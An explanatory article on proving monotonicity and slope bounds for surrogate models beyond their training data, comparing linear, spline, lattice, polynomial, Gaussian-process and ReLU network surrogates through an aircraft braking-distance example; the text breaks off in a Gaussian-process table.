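# Smoothness and monotonicity guarantees away from training data: simple models and neural networks compared

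## What does it mean to guarantee a model's behaviour where it has no data?

A surrogate model, or surrogate, is a fitted model that is faster or smaller than the reference function it replaces. The reference function might be a physics simulation, a very large table, or a physical relation that takes an experiment to measure. Engineers evaluate it at a limited number of inputs, fit the surrogate to the results, and then use the surrogate instead. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from fluid dynamics, weather forecasting, structural mechanics, finance and medicine.

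The surrogate returns a number for every input, although nobody has run the reference function on most of them. Some users can tolerate an occasional bad number at those untested inputs. Others need proof that the output moves in the right direction when an input changes, and that it never jumps. Such a proof takes almost no extra work for some kinds of model, but not for others.

### An estimate of braking distance

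Aircraft makers have good physical models of how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. These models take too much memory and computing time to run on board (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk on work at Airbus). A small neural network (a function built from many simple units with adjustable numbers) can replace them.

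Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis from a joint project with Airbus, examined a neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Ten of its fifteen inputs describe the state of the aircraft's four brakes. Worse brakes should mean a longer stopping distance, but in somewhere between 1.39% and 1.61% of the input space, the estimated distance gets shorter as a brake gets worse. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, count braking distance among the quantities whose underestimation can kill people.

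A sudden jump in a model's output does a different kind of harm. One patent, *LANDING DISTANCE MONITOR*, claims a system in which a neural network continually recomputes the remaining runway distance from readings such as airspeed, wind speed and air temperature, and triggers an alert when the distance is insufficient. These readings fluctuate, so if the estimate jumped by 200 metres whenever the wind reading crossed some value, the alert would switch on and off with the noise, or stay off until too late. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) therefore treats two properties of a surrogate as things to verify: that its output moves in the right direction when an input changes, and that it is locally stable (a small change in input causes no large change in output). *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) suggests that regulators may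 come to insist on the direction check.

### Gaps in the data, and areas beyond it

A region without data is any part of the input domain that contains no training points. It can be a gap between training points, as when the data include landing speeds of 60 and 62 metres per second but not 61. It can also lie beyond all the data, as when an aircraft lands at 75 metres per second and the data stop at 62.

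With one input, it is obvious whether a point lies inside or outside the range of the training data. With several, the usual dividing line is the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them all (in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them). *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard terms, interpolation for inside the hull and extrapolation for outside it. It also shows how quickly the hull stops containing new random points as the number of inputs grows. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of *N* earlier ones, for large *d*, when *N* is below 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion at *d* = 100. Real data behave similarly. When 50,000 training images of handwritten digits were each reduced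 by a random linear map to 10 numbers, 83% of test images fell inside the hull. With 20 numbers, 12% did, and with 30, none did.

This happens because, in many dimensions, most of a solid's volume lies near its surface, a point that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also makes. If each of fifteen input variables lies between a lower and an upper limit, the possible inputs form a box, and 79% of its volume lies within a twentieth of a side's length from some face.

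An engineer who can choose where to run the simulation can avoid extrapolation by running it at every corner of the input box, which takes 32,768 runs for fifteen inputs. The convex hull of the training data then equals the box, so every later input counts as interpolation. But the gaps between training points remain. Gauffriau and colleagues used a grid of 150,000 points for an aircraft simulation with six inputs, which is about seven values per input if the grid is even. Seven values for each of fifteen inputs would take 4.7 trillion runs. A surrogate with many inputs therefore predicts mostly in the gaps between training points, even when its training data reach every edge of the domain.

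### Monotone

The surrogate *f*, with inputs *x*₁, …, *x*_d, is monotone in *x*ᵢ if raising *x*ᵢ with the other inputs fixed never lowers *f* (or never raises it, for a relation that should fall). If this holds for only some inputs, *f* is partially monotone. For example, braking distance should rise with speed, but Vidot's network also takes as input the difference between the numbers of burst brakes on the left and right sides, and braking distance has no expected direction of change as that difference increases.

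If *f* is differentiable throughout a box, it never decreases in *x*ᵢ exactly when ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 at every point of the box. The derivative can be nonnegative at every training point and still be negative between them.

Vidot points out that discrete inputs need more care. A brake is normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of deterioration, and there is nothing halfway between burst and released. If someone fills in the missing values with decimals, *f* may dip between two real states and still be monotone on the states that exist. Some states also can't be ranked. One state of the four brakes is worse than another if no brake is better and at least one is worse. A burst front-left brake with three normal ones is therefore neither better nor worse than two altered brakes on the left, so monotonicity doesn't constrain how *f* ranks that pair.

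### Smooth, in three senses

Smoothness is a much looser word, with at least three meanings. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) calls it a "broad, vague, catch all term".

Mathematicians often mean that *f* has continuous derivatives. This is a local property with no number attached, and it permits very steep climbs. A slope bound, or Lipschitz constant, is a number *L* such that

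|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain,

so that the output never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. On a box, a derivative whose size never exceeds *L* is enough to establish it. A curvature bound limits how fast the slope itself can change, and people who study optimisation usually mean this when they call a function smooth. The first two functions below are the standard pair for telling slope from curvature, and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses them too.

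| Function, for all real x | Continuous derivative? | Smallest slope bound | Smallest curvature bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absolute value of x | no, kink at 0 | 1 | none |
| x² | yes | none | 2 |
| 1000x | yes | 1,000 | 0 |
| tanh(1000x) | yes | 1,000 | about 770,000 |

The last function has derivatives of every order, but it climbs from −0.99 to 0.99 while *x* moves by about 0.005, which would look like a jump on an instrument. The straight line 1000*x* has no curvature and is as steep as that function at its steepest point. Only the slope bound limits how far a small change in the input can move the output.

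Suppose an aircraft brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of *v* metres per second it stops in *v*²/4 metres, which is 900 metres from 60 metres per second and 961 from 62. The slope is *v*/2, so for speeds up to 70 the slope bound *L* is 35 metres of runway per metre per second, and an error of half a metre per second in the speed reading changes the calculated stopping distance by at most 17.5 metres. With more inputs, *L* depends on how we measure distance between input points, so we also have to decide how a metre per second compares with a tonne of weight.

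### ReLU networks

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, adds an offset to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Most networks use activations made of straight pieces, as *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) notes, and the best known is ReLU, which turns *z* into max(0, *z*). With two such layers, the network is

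h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), f(x) = w₃·h₂ + b₃.

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* until the outputs come close to the reference values at the training points. Vidot's braking network has this form, with 30 units in one layer and 29 in the other, for a total of 1,409 weights and offsets.

At any given input, each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs *z*. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, *f* is linear, so the graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. This makes *f* continuous, but in general it does not have continuous derivatives or a curvature bound. It always has a finite slope bound, because each layer stretches distances by a limited factor, ReLU stretches them by at most 1, and the factors multiply from layer to layer.

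A finite bound can still be very large. It could be 35 metres per metre per second or 35,000. Multiplying the factors gives a bound that holds for certain, but *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), on surrogates for walking robots, warns that it can greatly overestimate the network's true slope.

### Why test error cannot settle the matter

People usually judge a fitted model by measuring its error on held-out data. This gives decent evidence of its average accuracy on similar inputs, but it cannot establish that the model is smooth or monotonic.

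Take a surrogate that is exactly right in the constant-braking example, and suppose that all the data, training and test alike, lie on a grid with speeds of 60, 62, 64 and so on. Now add three ReLU units:

g(v) = max(0, v − 60) − 2·max(0, v − 61) + max(0, v − 62).

The function *g*(*v*) is a small tent that equals 0 up to 60, rises to 1 at 61, and is 0 again from 62 onwards. Adding 100·*g*(*v*) to the surrogate leaves the errors on the grid unchanged, but it raises the estimate at 61 from 930 to 1,030 metres, and the estimate then falls by 69 metres between 61 and 62 while the speed rises. The errors on the grid would still not change with 10,000 in place of 100. Any finite set of points leaves room for such a tent, in any number of dimensions. Large networks can approximate practically any function, but as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues remark, the theorems that show this do not guarantee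 the fit on unseen data.

Random test points do better than a grid, because at least one will probably fall inside a wide enough tent. However, they only support a claim about how often the model fails. Ducoffe reports a braking-distance surrogate, with its outputs shifted upwards for safety, that underestimated the reference at no more than about 1 in 100,000 test points. The statistically guaranteed bound on the failure rate was 4 in 10,000, and it held only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Those 4 in 10,000 could include every landing on a wet runway with burst brakes.

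In an even starker case, from a six-input aircraft simulation, Gauffriau and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the reference values plus 300. It overestimated the reference at 100% of the test points, but they still list it as having no formal guarantee. A second network with a similar typical error also scored 100%, and they had a proof for that one.

So something other than data has to rule out the tent, such as the model class. If the surrogate is *a* + *bv* and the fitting procedure allows only *b* ≥ 0, then no values of *a* and *b* produce a tent, and the surrogate is monotone by construction, whatever the data. Otherwise, someone has to prove the property over the whole domain for the particular function that training produced. A checkable proof of this kind is called a certificate. The attempt may also fail because the property is false. Vidot's analysis of the braking network,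 which took just under ten hours on a laptop, produced a map of the regions where the network's output moves in the wrong direction.

### Guarantees and tendencies, shape and accuracy

A shape guarantee is a proof that the fitted model is monotone, or has a stated slope bound, at every input in a stated domain, including where there is no data. Many methods for improving a network's shape give something weaker. A soft penalty, for instance, adds a term to the training objective that increases when the network violates the desired shape. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) distinguishes such penalties, which discourage violations, from constraints on the network's architecture, which exclude them. Training programs normally evaluate the penalty at a finite number of sampled inputs, so the network can still violate the desired shape between them.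 A network trained this way may be monotone everywhere, but confirming that requires a separate check.

A surrogate with a real shape guarantee can still be inaccurate. For example, one that returns 1,000 metres for every landing is monotone in all its inputs and has a slope bound of zero. An accurate surrogate may also not be monotone, because its predictions can ripple up and down while staying within one metre of the truth everywhere.

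A shape guarantee limits the surrogate's own output, and the limits differ between gaps in the data and areas beyond it. Suppose a monotone surrogate matches the reference values of 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 961 metres at 62. At 61, its output must lie between those values, which excludes the 100-metre tent. At 75, beyond the last data point, monotonicity only requires an output of at least 961 metres, so even 10,000 would be allowed. A slope bound of 40 metres per metre per second would cap the output there at 1,481 metres.

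To draw conclusions about the surrogate's error in predicting the true stopping distance from its shape, we have to assume something about the reference function. Gauffriau and colleagues explicitly assume that the reference function is itself monotone, which lets them build a surrogate that provably never underestimates it. An engineer can check the surrogate's shape from its weights alone, but the assumption about the reference function has to come from the physics.

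## Why can the shape of a linear or simple nonlinear model be read from its coefficients?

A linear surrogate has the form

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d.

Raising *x*ᵢ by one unit changes the output by *a*ᵢ, regardless of the starting value of *x*ᵢ or the values of the other inputs. So *f* never decreases in *x*ᵢ if and only if *a*ᵢ ≥ 0, and this holds across all possible inputs, including those far from the training data.

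The coefficients also give the slope bound. If we use straight-line distance between inputs, the smallest valid bound is √(a₁² + … + a_d²). If distance means the largest change in any one input, the smallest bound is |a₁| + … + |a_d|. Suppose a stopping-distance model adds 35 metres for each extra metre per second of speed and 12 metres for each extra tonne. Its slope bound is 37 by the first measure and 47 by the second, so if each reading is wrong by at most one unit, the estimate shifts by at most 47 metres.

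These conditions are easy to impose during fitting. Curmei and Hall (2020), in *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials*, let the user choose a lower and an upper limit for the slope in each input. Limits of 0 and infinity make the model increasing, and limits of −*M* and *M* limit how steeply it can rise or fall. In a linear model these are limits on the coefficients, and least-squares fitting becomes a quadratic program (minimising a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities). Computers can solve this program quickly because the function is convex, or bowl-shaped.

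### Generalised linear models

A generalised linear model puts a fixed curve, the link function *g*, between the linear formula and the output:

g(f(x)) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d.

*Shape constrained additive models* (Pya and Wood, 2014) specifies that the link *g* is monotone. If *g* is increasing, *f* goes up exactly when the linear formula does, so the sign of *a*ᵢ still shows whether *f* rises or falls with input *i* everywhere. A decreasing link, such as 1/*f*, reverses the direction for every input.

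For example, an aircraft that brakes from speed *v* with constant deceleration *b* stops in *v*²/(2*b*) metres. Taking logarithms gives

log f = 2 log v − log b − log 2,

which is linear in log *v* and log *b*. The coefficients 2 and −1 show that the distance rises with speed and falls with harder braking, at all positive values of both, although the formula is neither linear nor additive on the original scale.

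The slope in *x*ᵢ is now *a*ᵢ times the slope of the inverse link, so its bound depends on the link as well as the coefficients. The logistic link, which people use for probabilities, has an inverse that is never steeper than 1/4, so the model's slope bound is at most a quarter of the linear formula's. With a logarithmic link, the slope is *a*ᵢ·*f*(*x*), which is unbounded over the whole space. On a box it is bounded, because *f* is largest at the corner where every input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every other input is at its lower limit.

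Actuaries rely on models of this kind and often require the effect of a risk factor to be smooth or monotone. *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet* (2024) calls this "trivial" to ensure in a generalised linear model, unlike in the deep networks it trains for the same job.

### Quadratic models on a box

Now let the slope vary. Take

p(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂, with both inputs between −2 and 2.

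The slope in *x*₁ is 3 + *x*₂. This is linear, so checking the corners of the box is enough to find its minimum. That minimum is 1, so *p* increases in *x*₁ throughout the box. The slope in *x*₂ is *x*₁, which takes both signs, so *p* is only partially monotone. The two slopes are at most 5 and 2 in size, and both reach those values at the corner (2, 2), so the slope bound in straight-line distance is √29, or about 5.4.

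Requiring every coefficient to be positive would be too strict a test of whether a function is increasing. The function 3*x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂ has a negative coefficient, but its slope in *x*₁ also stays between 1 and 5 inside the box. The result also depends on the limits of the box, since at *x*₂ = −4, which is outside it, the slope of *p* in *x*₁ is −1.

A quadratic's slope with respect to *x*ᵢ is a constant plus a multiple of each input, so we can find its minimum by setting each input to whichever limit makes its term smaller. With fifteen inputs, this avoids checking all 32,768 corners of the input range. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials with and without Semidefinite Programming* (Hall, 2018) describes an equivalent check that solves one linear program per input.

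During fitting, the worst corner changes as the coefficients change. Curmei and Hall get around this by writing the slope as a nonnegative constant plus nonnegative multiples of the distances to the limits of the box. In the example,

3 + x₂ = 1 + 1·(x₂ + 2).

Since *x*₂ + 2 is never negative in the box, neither is the slope. Adding up the right-hand side confirms the identity. Every linear function that is nonnegative on a box can be written this way, so the fitting problem can include the multipliers as extra nonnegative unknowns and still be a quadratic program. Curmei and Hall prove that the fitting problem is NP-hard for cubic and higher polynomials, so this approach stops working above degree two.

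### Additive models with monotone splines

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

The slope in *x*ᵢ is just the slope of *f*ᵢ, so checking the whole model means checking *d* separate curves.

The curves are often splines, made of polynomial pieces that meet smoothly at points called knots. The usual way to write one is as a sum Σ γⱼBⱼ(x), where each B-spline *B*ⱼ is a fixed bump covering a few neighbouring intervals between knots, and only the coefficients γⱼ come from the data. If the knots are a distance *h* apart, the slope of the curve is

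Σ ((γⱼ − γⱼ₋₁)/h) · Cⱼ(x),

where the *C*ⱼ are B-splines of one degree lower. These are never negative, and they add up to 1 at every point between the first knot and the last. The slope at any point is therefore a weighted average of the steps between neighbouring coefficients, divided by *h*. If the coefficients never decrease along the list, the slope can't be negative anywhere. If no step is larger than *Lh*, the slope never exceeds *L*. With knots every 2 metres per second, for example, a slope bound of 40 metres per metre per second only requires neighbouring coefficients to lie within 80 metres of each other.

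Pya and Wood note that a spline made of quadratic pieces is monotone if and only if its coefficients are in order. *cgam* (2018), which describes a statistics package, gives an equivalent rule for a different set of building blocks, under which the curve is increasing exactly when all the coefficients are positive.

For cubic splines, ordered coefficients are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. A single cubic piece on the interval from 0 to 1 with coefficients 0, 2, 1 and 3 is the polynomial 6*x*³ − 9*x*² + 6*x*. Its slope never drops below 1.5, although its coefficients are out of order. *Monotone Cubic B-Splines with a Neural-Network Generator* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition that the slope must be nonnegative at both ends and wherever the second derivative is zero. The points where the second derivative is zero move when the coefficients change, so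 the exact condition isn't a fixed list of linear inequalities, and the paper uses ordered coefficients instead.

Requiring ordered coefficients may reduce accuracy. For noiseless data from a strictly increasing function, Wang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*J*² with *J* ordered coefficients, compared with 1/*J*⁸ under the exact condition. They consider the 1/*J*² bound loose, so the real gap may be smaller.

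A monotone curve can still be bumpy. Pya and Wood fitted a monotone spline with 25 coefficients to simulated data, and it showed a lot of spurious variation until they added a roughness penalty. The penalty compares successive steps between coefficients and is zero when all the steps are equal, which makes the curve a straight line. It only encourages smoothness, but the coefficients stay in order whatever its weight.

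There are several ways to enforce the ordering. *Trimmed Constrained Mixed Effects Models* (2019) writes γ₁ − γ₂ ≤ 0, γ₂ − γ₃ ≤ 0 and so on as the rows of one matrix, to which the user can add further constraints. Pya and Wood instead set each coefficient equal to the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the curve must be monotone. They prefer this because inequality constraints interfere with choosing the roughness penalty's weight automatically. However, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

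Some methods use a soft penalty for monotonicity too. *A Semiparametric Nonlinear Mixed Effects Model with Penalized Splines Using Automatic Differentiation* (2026) penalises violations of monotonicity during fitting, because the way its model handles smoothness makes the coefficients difficult to constrain directly. A large enough penalty makes the curve "effectively" monotone, which is weaker than a guarantee. But a user of such a spline can check the fitted coefficients afterwards, and if they are in order, this proves that the curve is monotone.

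The same idea works for inputs with ordered categories, which *A Unified Framework of Constrained Regression* (2014) also covers. Each of the five brake states in Vidot's problem would get its own coefficient, so nobody would need to invent values between "burst" and "released". Four inequalities would ensure that a worse state never shortens the estimated distance.

### Interpolated look-up tables

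In an additive model, the effect of speed can't depend on the condition of the brakes. A look-up table allows that dependence. It stores the output at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) fits the stored values, which it calls the lattice, directly to data.

Here is a small lattice for stopping distance, filled in from the formula *v*²/(2*b*):

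| | Speed 60 m/s | Speed 70 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good brakes (deceleration 2 m/s²) | 900 m | 1,225 m |
| Worn brakes (deceleration 1.5 m/s²) | 1,200 m | 1,633 m |

Let *u* go from 0 to 1 as speed goes from 60 to 70, and let *w* go from 0 to 1 as the brakes go from good to worn. The interpolated estimate is

f(u, w) = 900(1−u)(1−w) + 1225u(1−w) + 1200(1−u)w + 1633uw,

and its slope in *u* is

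325(1−w) + 433w.

So the slope is again a weighted average, here of the differences between neighbouring entries in the table. If both differences are nonnegative, the estimate never falls as speed rises, for any mixture of good and worn brakes. Both must be nonnegative for this to hold, because the slope equals one difference at *w* = 0 and the other at *w* = 1. The larger difference is the maximum slope, so the estimate rises by at most about 43 metres for each extra metre per second of speed.

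Gupta and colleagues prove the same result for any number of inputs. With *D* inputs and two grid values for each, the lattice has 2^D entries, and checking monotonicity in all inputs takes D·2^(D−1) comparisons between neighbouring entries. On finer grids, the same check applies to each cell, though the function has kinks where cells meet.

With two grid values per input, the estimate is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed. To add curvature, Gupta and colleagues first pass each input through a learned one-dimensional curve. The combined model is still monotone if that curve is increasing, but fitting the curves and the lattice together is not a convex problem. On real tasks with up to sixteen inputs and hundreds of millions of training examples, their models were about as accurate as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They saw no loss of accuracy from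 requiring monotonicity on problems where it was a sensible assumption.

### A finite list of linear inequalities

Linear models, quadratics, splines and lattices can all be written as

f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_m φ_m(x),

where the functions φₖ are fixed and fitting only chooses the parameters θₖ. At any single input, "the slope is nonnegative" is one linear inequality in θ. A box contains infinitely many inputs, so in principle there are infinitely many inequalities. In these models a finite list implies all the rest, because the slope at every point is a combination, with nonnegative weights, of finitely many quantities on the list. The list has the form *Aθ* ≤ *b* (for quadratics, θ includes the extra multipliers).

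The matrix *A* depends on the knots, the grid or the limits of the box, not on the training outputs. The data affect which θ the fitting procedure picks, but every θ that satisfies the listed constraints also has the right shape between data points. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) uses the example of a model for law school applicants. The model's developers can promise before training that a higher grade average or test score will never count against an applicant.

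The list also makes optimisation easier. Any weighted average of two parameter settings that satisfy the list also satisfies it, so the allowed settings form a convex set. Squared error is a convex function of θ, so any locally best solution within that set is also the best overall.

The size of the list varies enormously. For fifteen inputs, with monotonicity in all of them:

| Model | Parameters | Inequalities |
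| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 16 | 15 |
| Quadratic on a box | 136 | 465, all on the extra multipliers |
| Additive, 10 spline coefficients per input | 150 | 135 |
| Lattice, 2 grid values per input | 32,768 | 245,760 |

### Beyond the last knot or grid cell

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its guarantee holds at any distance from the training data. A generalised linear model also keeps its direction everywhere, though with a logarithmic link it can become very steep. A quadratic can change direction just outside its box, as *p* does when *x*₂ falls below −3.

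For splines and lattices, the software determines the behaviour outside the grid. According to R Documentation's *Prediction from fitted SCAM model*, the *scam* package for monotone splines extrapolates linearly beyond the range of the knots. If the line has the same slope as the curve at the last knot, it preserves both the curve's direction and its slope bound.

The lattice layer in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, moves any input outside the grid to the nearest edge, so the output is constant beyond that edge. This satisfies both guarantees but can be dangerously wrong. For a landing at 75 metres per second with good brakes, the small lattice above would return 1,225 metres, its value for 70, while the formula gives 1,406. A spline that matched the formula up to 70 and continued in a straight line would return 1,400.

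Users can turn this clipping off in TensorFlow's interpolation function. The interpolation weights then shrink linearly towards zero as the input moves away from the grid, so the estimated stopping distance would eventually fall as the aircraft got faster. The ordered grid values guarantee monotonicity only inside the grid.

### What these models cannot represent

A linear model has no curvature. This hardly matters between 60 and 70 metres per second, where the best straight line stays within about 3 metres of *v*²/4, but between 0 and 70 every straight line is off by at least 153 metres at some speed.

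An additive model can fit curves, but it has no interactions. In the braking table, the extra 10 metres per second adds 325 metres with good brakes and 433 with worn ones. An additive model must use the same figure for both, so even its best fit is off by 27 metres at all four corners. A logarithmic scale removes this error completely because the effects of speed and braking multiply. Real relationships often don't follow such a simple form. Curmei and Hall used data from 65 industry sectors to compare shape-constrained polynomials with the traditional Cobb–Douglas formula for economic output, which is linear in logarithms. The polynomials did better in 50 of the sectors.

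Splines can also include interactions if they have a coefficient for every combination of positions along the inputs. Pya and Wood's ordering condition extends directly to such splines, but ten positions for each of fifteen inputs would require 10¹⁵ coefficients. Lattices grow the same way. With only two grid values per input, each additional input doubles the table, which reaches about a million entries at twenty inputs and a billion at thirty.

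A single prediction from a large table can be computed quickly. For *D* inputs, Gupta and colleagues use a form of interpolation that needs only *D* + 1 of the 2^D surrounding entries and the same ordering conditions, and it takes 2 microseconds with twenty inputs. The number of parameters sets the practical limit, and finer grids reach it much sooner. A grid with 17 values per input, a resolution that earlier researchers used for colour printers, needs 4,913 entries for three inputs and about 3 × 10¹⁸ for fifteen. Deep lattice networks avoid the single huge table by combining many small ones.

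## Which simple models misbehave away from data?

A cubic polynomial in one input has only four coefficients, but a cubic that fits rising data may still fall elsewhere. Take

y = x³ − 3x.

The cubic *x*³ − 3*x* rises from −2 at *x* = 1 to 18 at *x* = 3. Suppose the reference function follows this curve on that interval and rises everywhere else. An engineer who fits a cubic to the function's values at any four points between 1 and 3 will recover the curve exactly, and the fit will match every further test on that interval. But the cubic's slope, 3*x*² − 3, is negative between −1 and 1, so the fitted cubic falls from 2 to −2 there while the reference function rises.

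### High-degree polynomials

Polynomials of higher degree can also have large errors between the data points. The standard example, which Carl Runge published in 1901, is the function 1/(1 + 25*x*²) on the interval from −1 to 1, a smooth bump of height 1. The polynomial of degree 10 that passes through it at 11 evenly spaced points misses it by up to 1.9 near the ends of the interval. With 21 points and degree 20, the largest error is about 60.

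The error at *x* is the product of two factors. One depends on the function's higher derivatives, and for Runge's function it grows quickly with the degree. The other is

(x − x₀)(x − x₁) … (x − x_n),

the product of the distances from *x* to all the data points. Near an end of the interval, most of the data points are far away, so this product is large. With 11 evenly spaced points, it is 67 times larger in the middle of the last gap than in the middle of a central gap. Half a gap beyond the last point, it is another 21 times larger.

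An engineer who can choose the inputs can place more of them near the ends of the interval, which reduces the largest error at degree 10 to about 0.11. This doesn't help outside the interval, where the highest power soon dominates. Increasing *x* by 10% multiplies *x*¹⁰ by 2.6. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) cites oscillation and poor extrapolation as drawbacks of using high-degree polynomials to model how soft tissue responds to loads.

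### Checking a cubic is NP-hard

With one input, checking that a cubic always rises only requires finding the minimum of its slope, which is a parabola. Hall proves that with many inputs, it is NP-hard to decide whether a cubic rises or falls as required in each specified input throughout a given box. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

The proof turns a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into a question about slopes. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. MAX-CUT asks whether a graph has a cut of at least a given size.

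Give each node *i* an input *x*ᵢ between −1 and 1. If every node has the same number of edges, Hall's construction gives a cubic whose slope in *x*₁ is

k − ¼ · (sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges).

For other graphs, the formula has an extra term that is zero at the corners of the box. Each corner sets every input to −1 or 1, which divides the nodes into two groups. An edge inside a group contributes 0 to the sum, and an edge between the groups contributes 4. The slope at a corner is therefore *k* minus the number of edges between the groups, which is the size of the cut. The formula is concave (it curves downwards), so its minimum over the box is at a corner. The cubic is therefore increasing in *x*₁ exactly when no cut has more than *k* edges, so a fast monotonicity test for cubics would also solve MAX-CUT.

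For example, a triangle has three nodes and three edges, and its largest cut has size 2. With *k* = 2, the cubic increases in *x*₁ throughout the box. With *k* = 1, its slope in *x*₁ is −1 at the corner (1, −1, −1).

Curmei and Hall extend the result from checking to fitting. They take exact values of a given cubic at enough points that no other cubic fits them all. A program that found the best monotone fit to these values would reach zero error only if the given cubic were monotone, so it would also solve the checking problem.

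These results concern how the work grows with the number of inputs. A computer can easily try all 32,768 corners of a box for one of Hall's cubics with fifteen inputs, but a hundred inputs give about 10³⁰ corners, which is too many to try. Quadratics avoid this problem because their slopes are linear, which makes the worst corner easy to find.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

Although no fast test works for every cubic, many polynomials have a short proof of monotonicity. On the interval from 1 to 3, the slope of *x*³ − 3*x* satisfies

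3x² − 3 = 6(x − 1)² + 3(3 − x)(x − 1).

The first term on the right is a square, so it can't be negative. The second is a positive number times (3 − *x*)(*x* − 1), which is nonnegative between 1 and 3. The slope is therefore nonnegative on the whole interval. Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity.

With more inputs, Curmei and Hall look for an identity of the form

slope = s₀(x) + Σ sᵢ(x) · (uᵢ − xᵢ)(xᵢ − lᵢ),

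where *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the limits of the box and each *s* is a sum of squares of polynomials. A polynomial *s* is a sum of squares exactly when it equals *z*ᵀ*Qz*, where *z* lists the powers and products of the inputs up to half the degree of *s*, and *Q* is a positive semidefinite matrix (one for which *z*ᵀ*Qz* is never negative, whatever numbers *z* contains). Finding such matrices while matching the coefficients on both sides is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. The solver can choose the surrogate's coefficients at the same time, so it fits the polynomial and produces the certificate together.

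The size of the semidefinite program depends on the polynomial's degree and the number of inputs, not on the number of data points. For fifteen inputs, the largest matrix needed to certify one slope has at least 16 rows for a cubic, 136 for degree 4, and 816 for degree 6. For degree 6, the solver also has to match 54,264 coefficients, and each monotone input needs a separate certificate. Hall calls semidefinite programming computationally demanding for large problems and develops approximations based on linear programs, which need less computation.

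The search can also miss a polynomial that is monotone. In the triangle example, with *k* = 2.1, the slope is at least 0.1 everywhere in the box. But if the multipliers *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are constants, no certificate exists unless *k* is at least 2.25. A theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees that any slope that is strictly positive on the box has a certificate with multipliers of some high enough degree, but that degree isn't known in advance. Curmei and Hall found that raising the degree of the multipliers made little or no difference to test error.

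They also tested how the constraints affect accuracy. Their reference function was the worst-case cost of an inventory contract, which depends on five terms under negotiation and can take 15 minutes to compute. A polynomial of degree 6 in five variables has 462 coefficients, so with 400 training contracts the ordinary polynomial fitted the training data perfectly, but its worst error on test contracts was 225%. The shape-constrained polynomial had a worst error of 1.9%. With degree 2 and only 21 coefficients, the ordinary polynomial did slightly better, with a worst error of 4.3% against 5.9%. So the constraints mattered most when there were too few data to determine the coefficients.

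The certificate covers only the stated box. The one above for *x*³ − 3*x* is valid, but the cubic is decreasing just below *x* = 1. Some other shape-constrained models can't make predictions outside the data. The convex least-squares estimator, which Curmei and Hall compared with their method, fits a bowl-shaped surface made of flat pieces and has no finite prediction outside the convex hull of its training points. With six inputs, 84% of random test points lay outside the hull of 100 training points, and 56% lay outside the hull of 500.

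### Gaussian processes return to their prior mean

Gaussian process regression, also known as kriging, starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with the data. The user chooses a prior mean, which is the prediction before any data arrive, and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. The default kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

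times a constant, where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the relation fades with distance. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, show that the updated prediction is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs. With a constant prior mean *m*, this gives

f(x) = m + a₁k(x, x₁) + … + a_N k(x, x_N).

The prediction *f* is a constant plus one smooth, weighted bump per data point, so it has derivatives of every order. A bump of height 1 is never steeper than 0.61/ℓ, so the slope of *f* at every input is at most 0.61/ℓ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This bound can be far too high when large positive and negative weights nearly cancel.

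The weights don't make the function monotone, however. Every bump fades to zero, so far from the data the prediction returns to *m*. Take the two stopping distances for good brakes, 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 1,225 at 70, with the prior mean set to their average and a length scale of 5:

| Speed | Gaussian process | v²/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 m/s | 1,225 m | 1,225 m |
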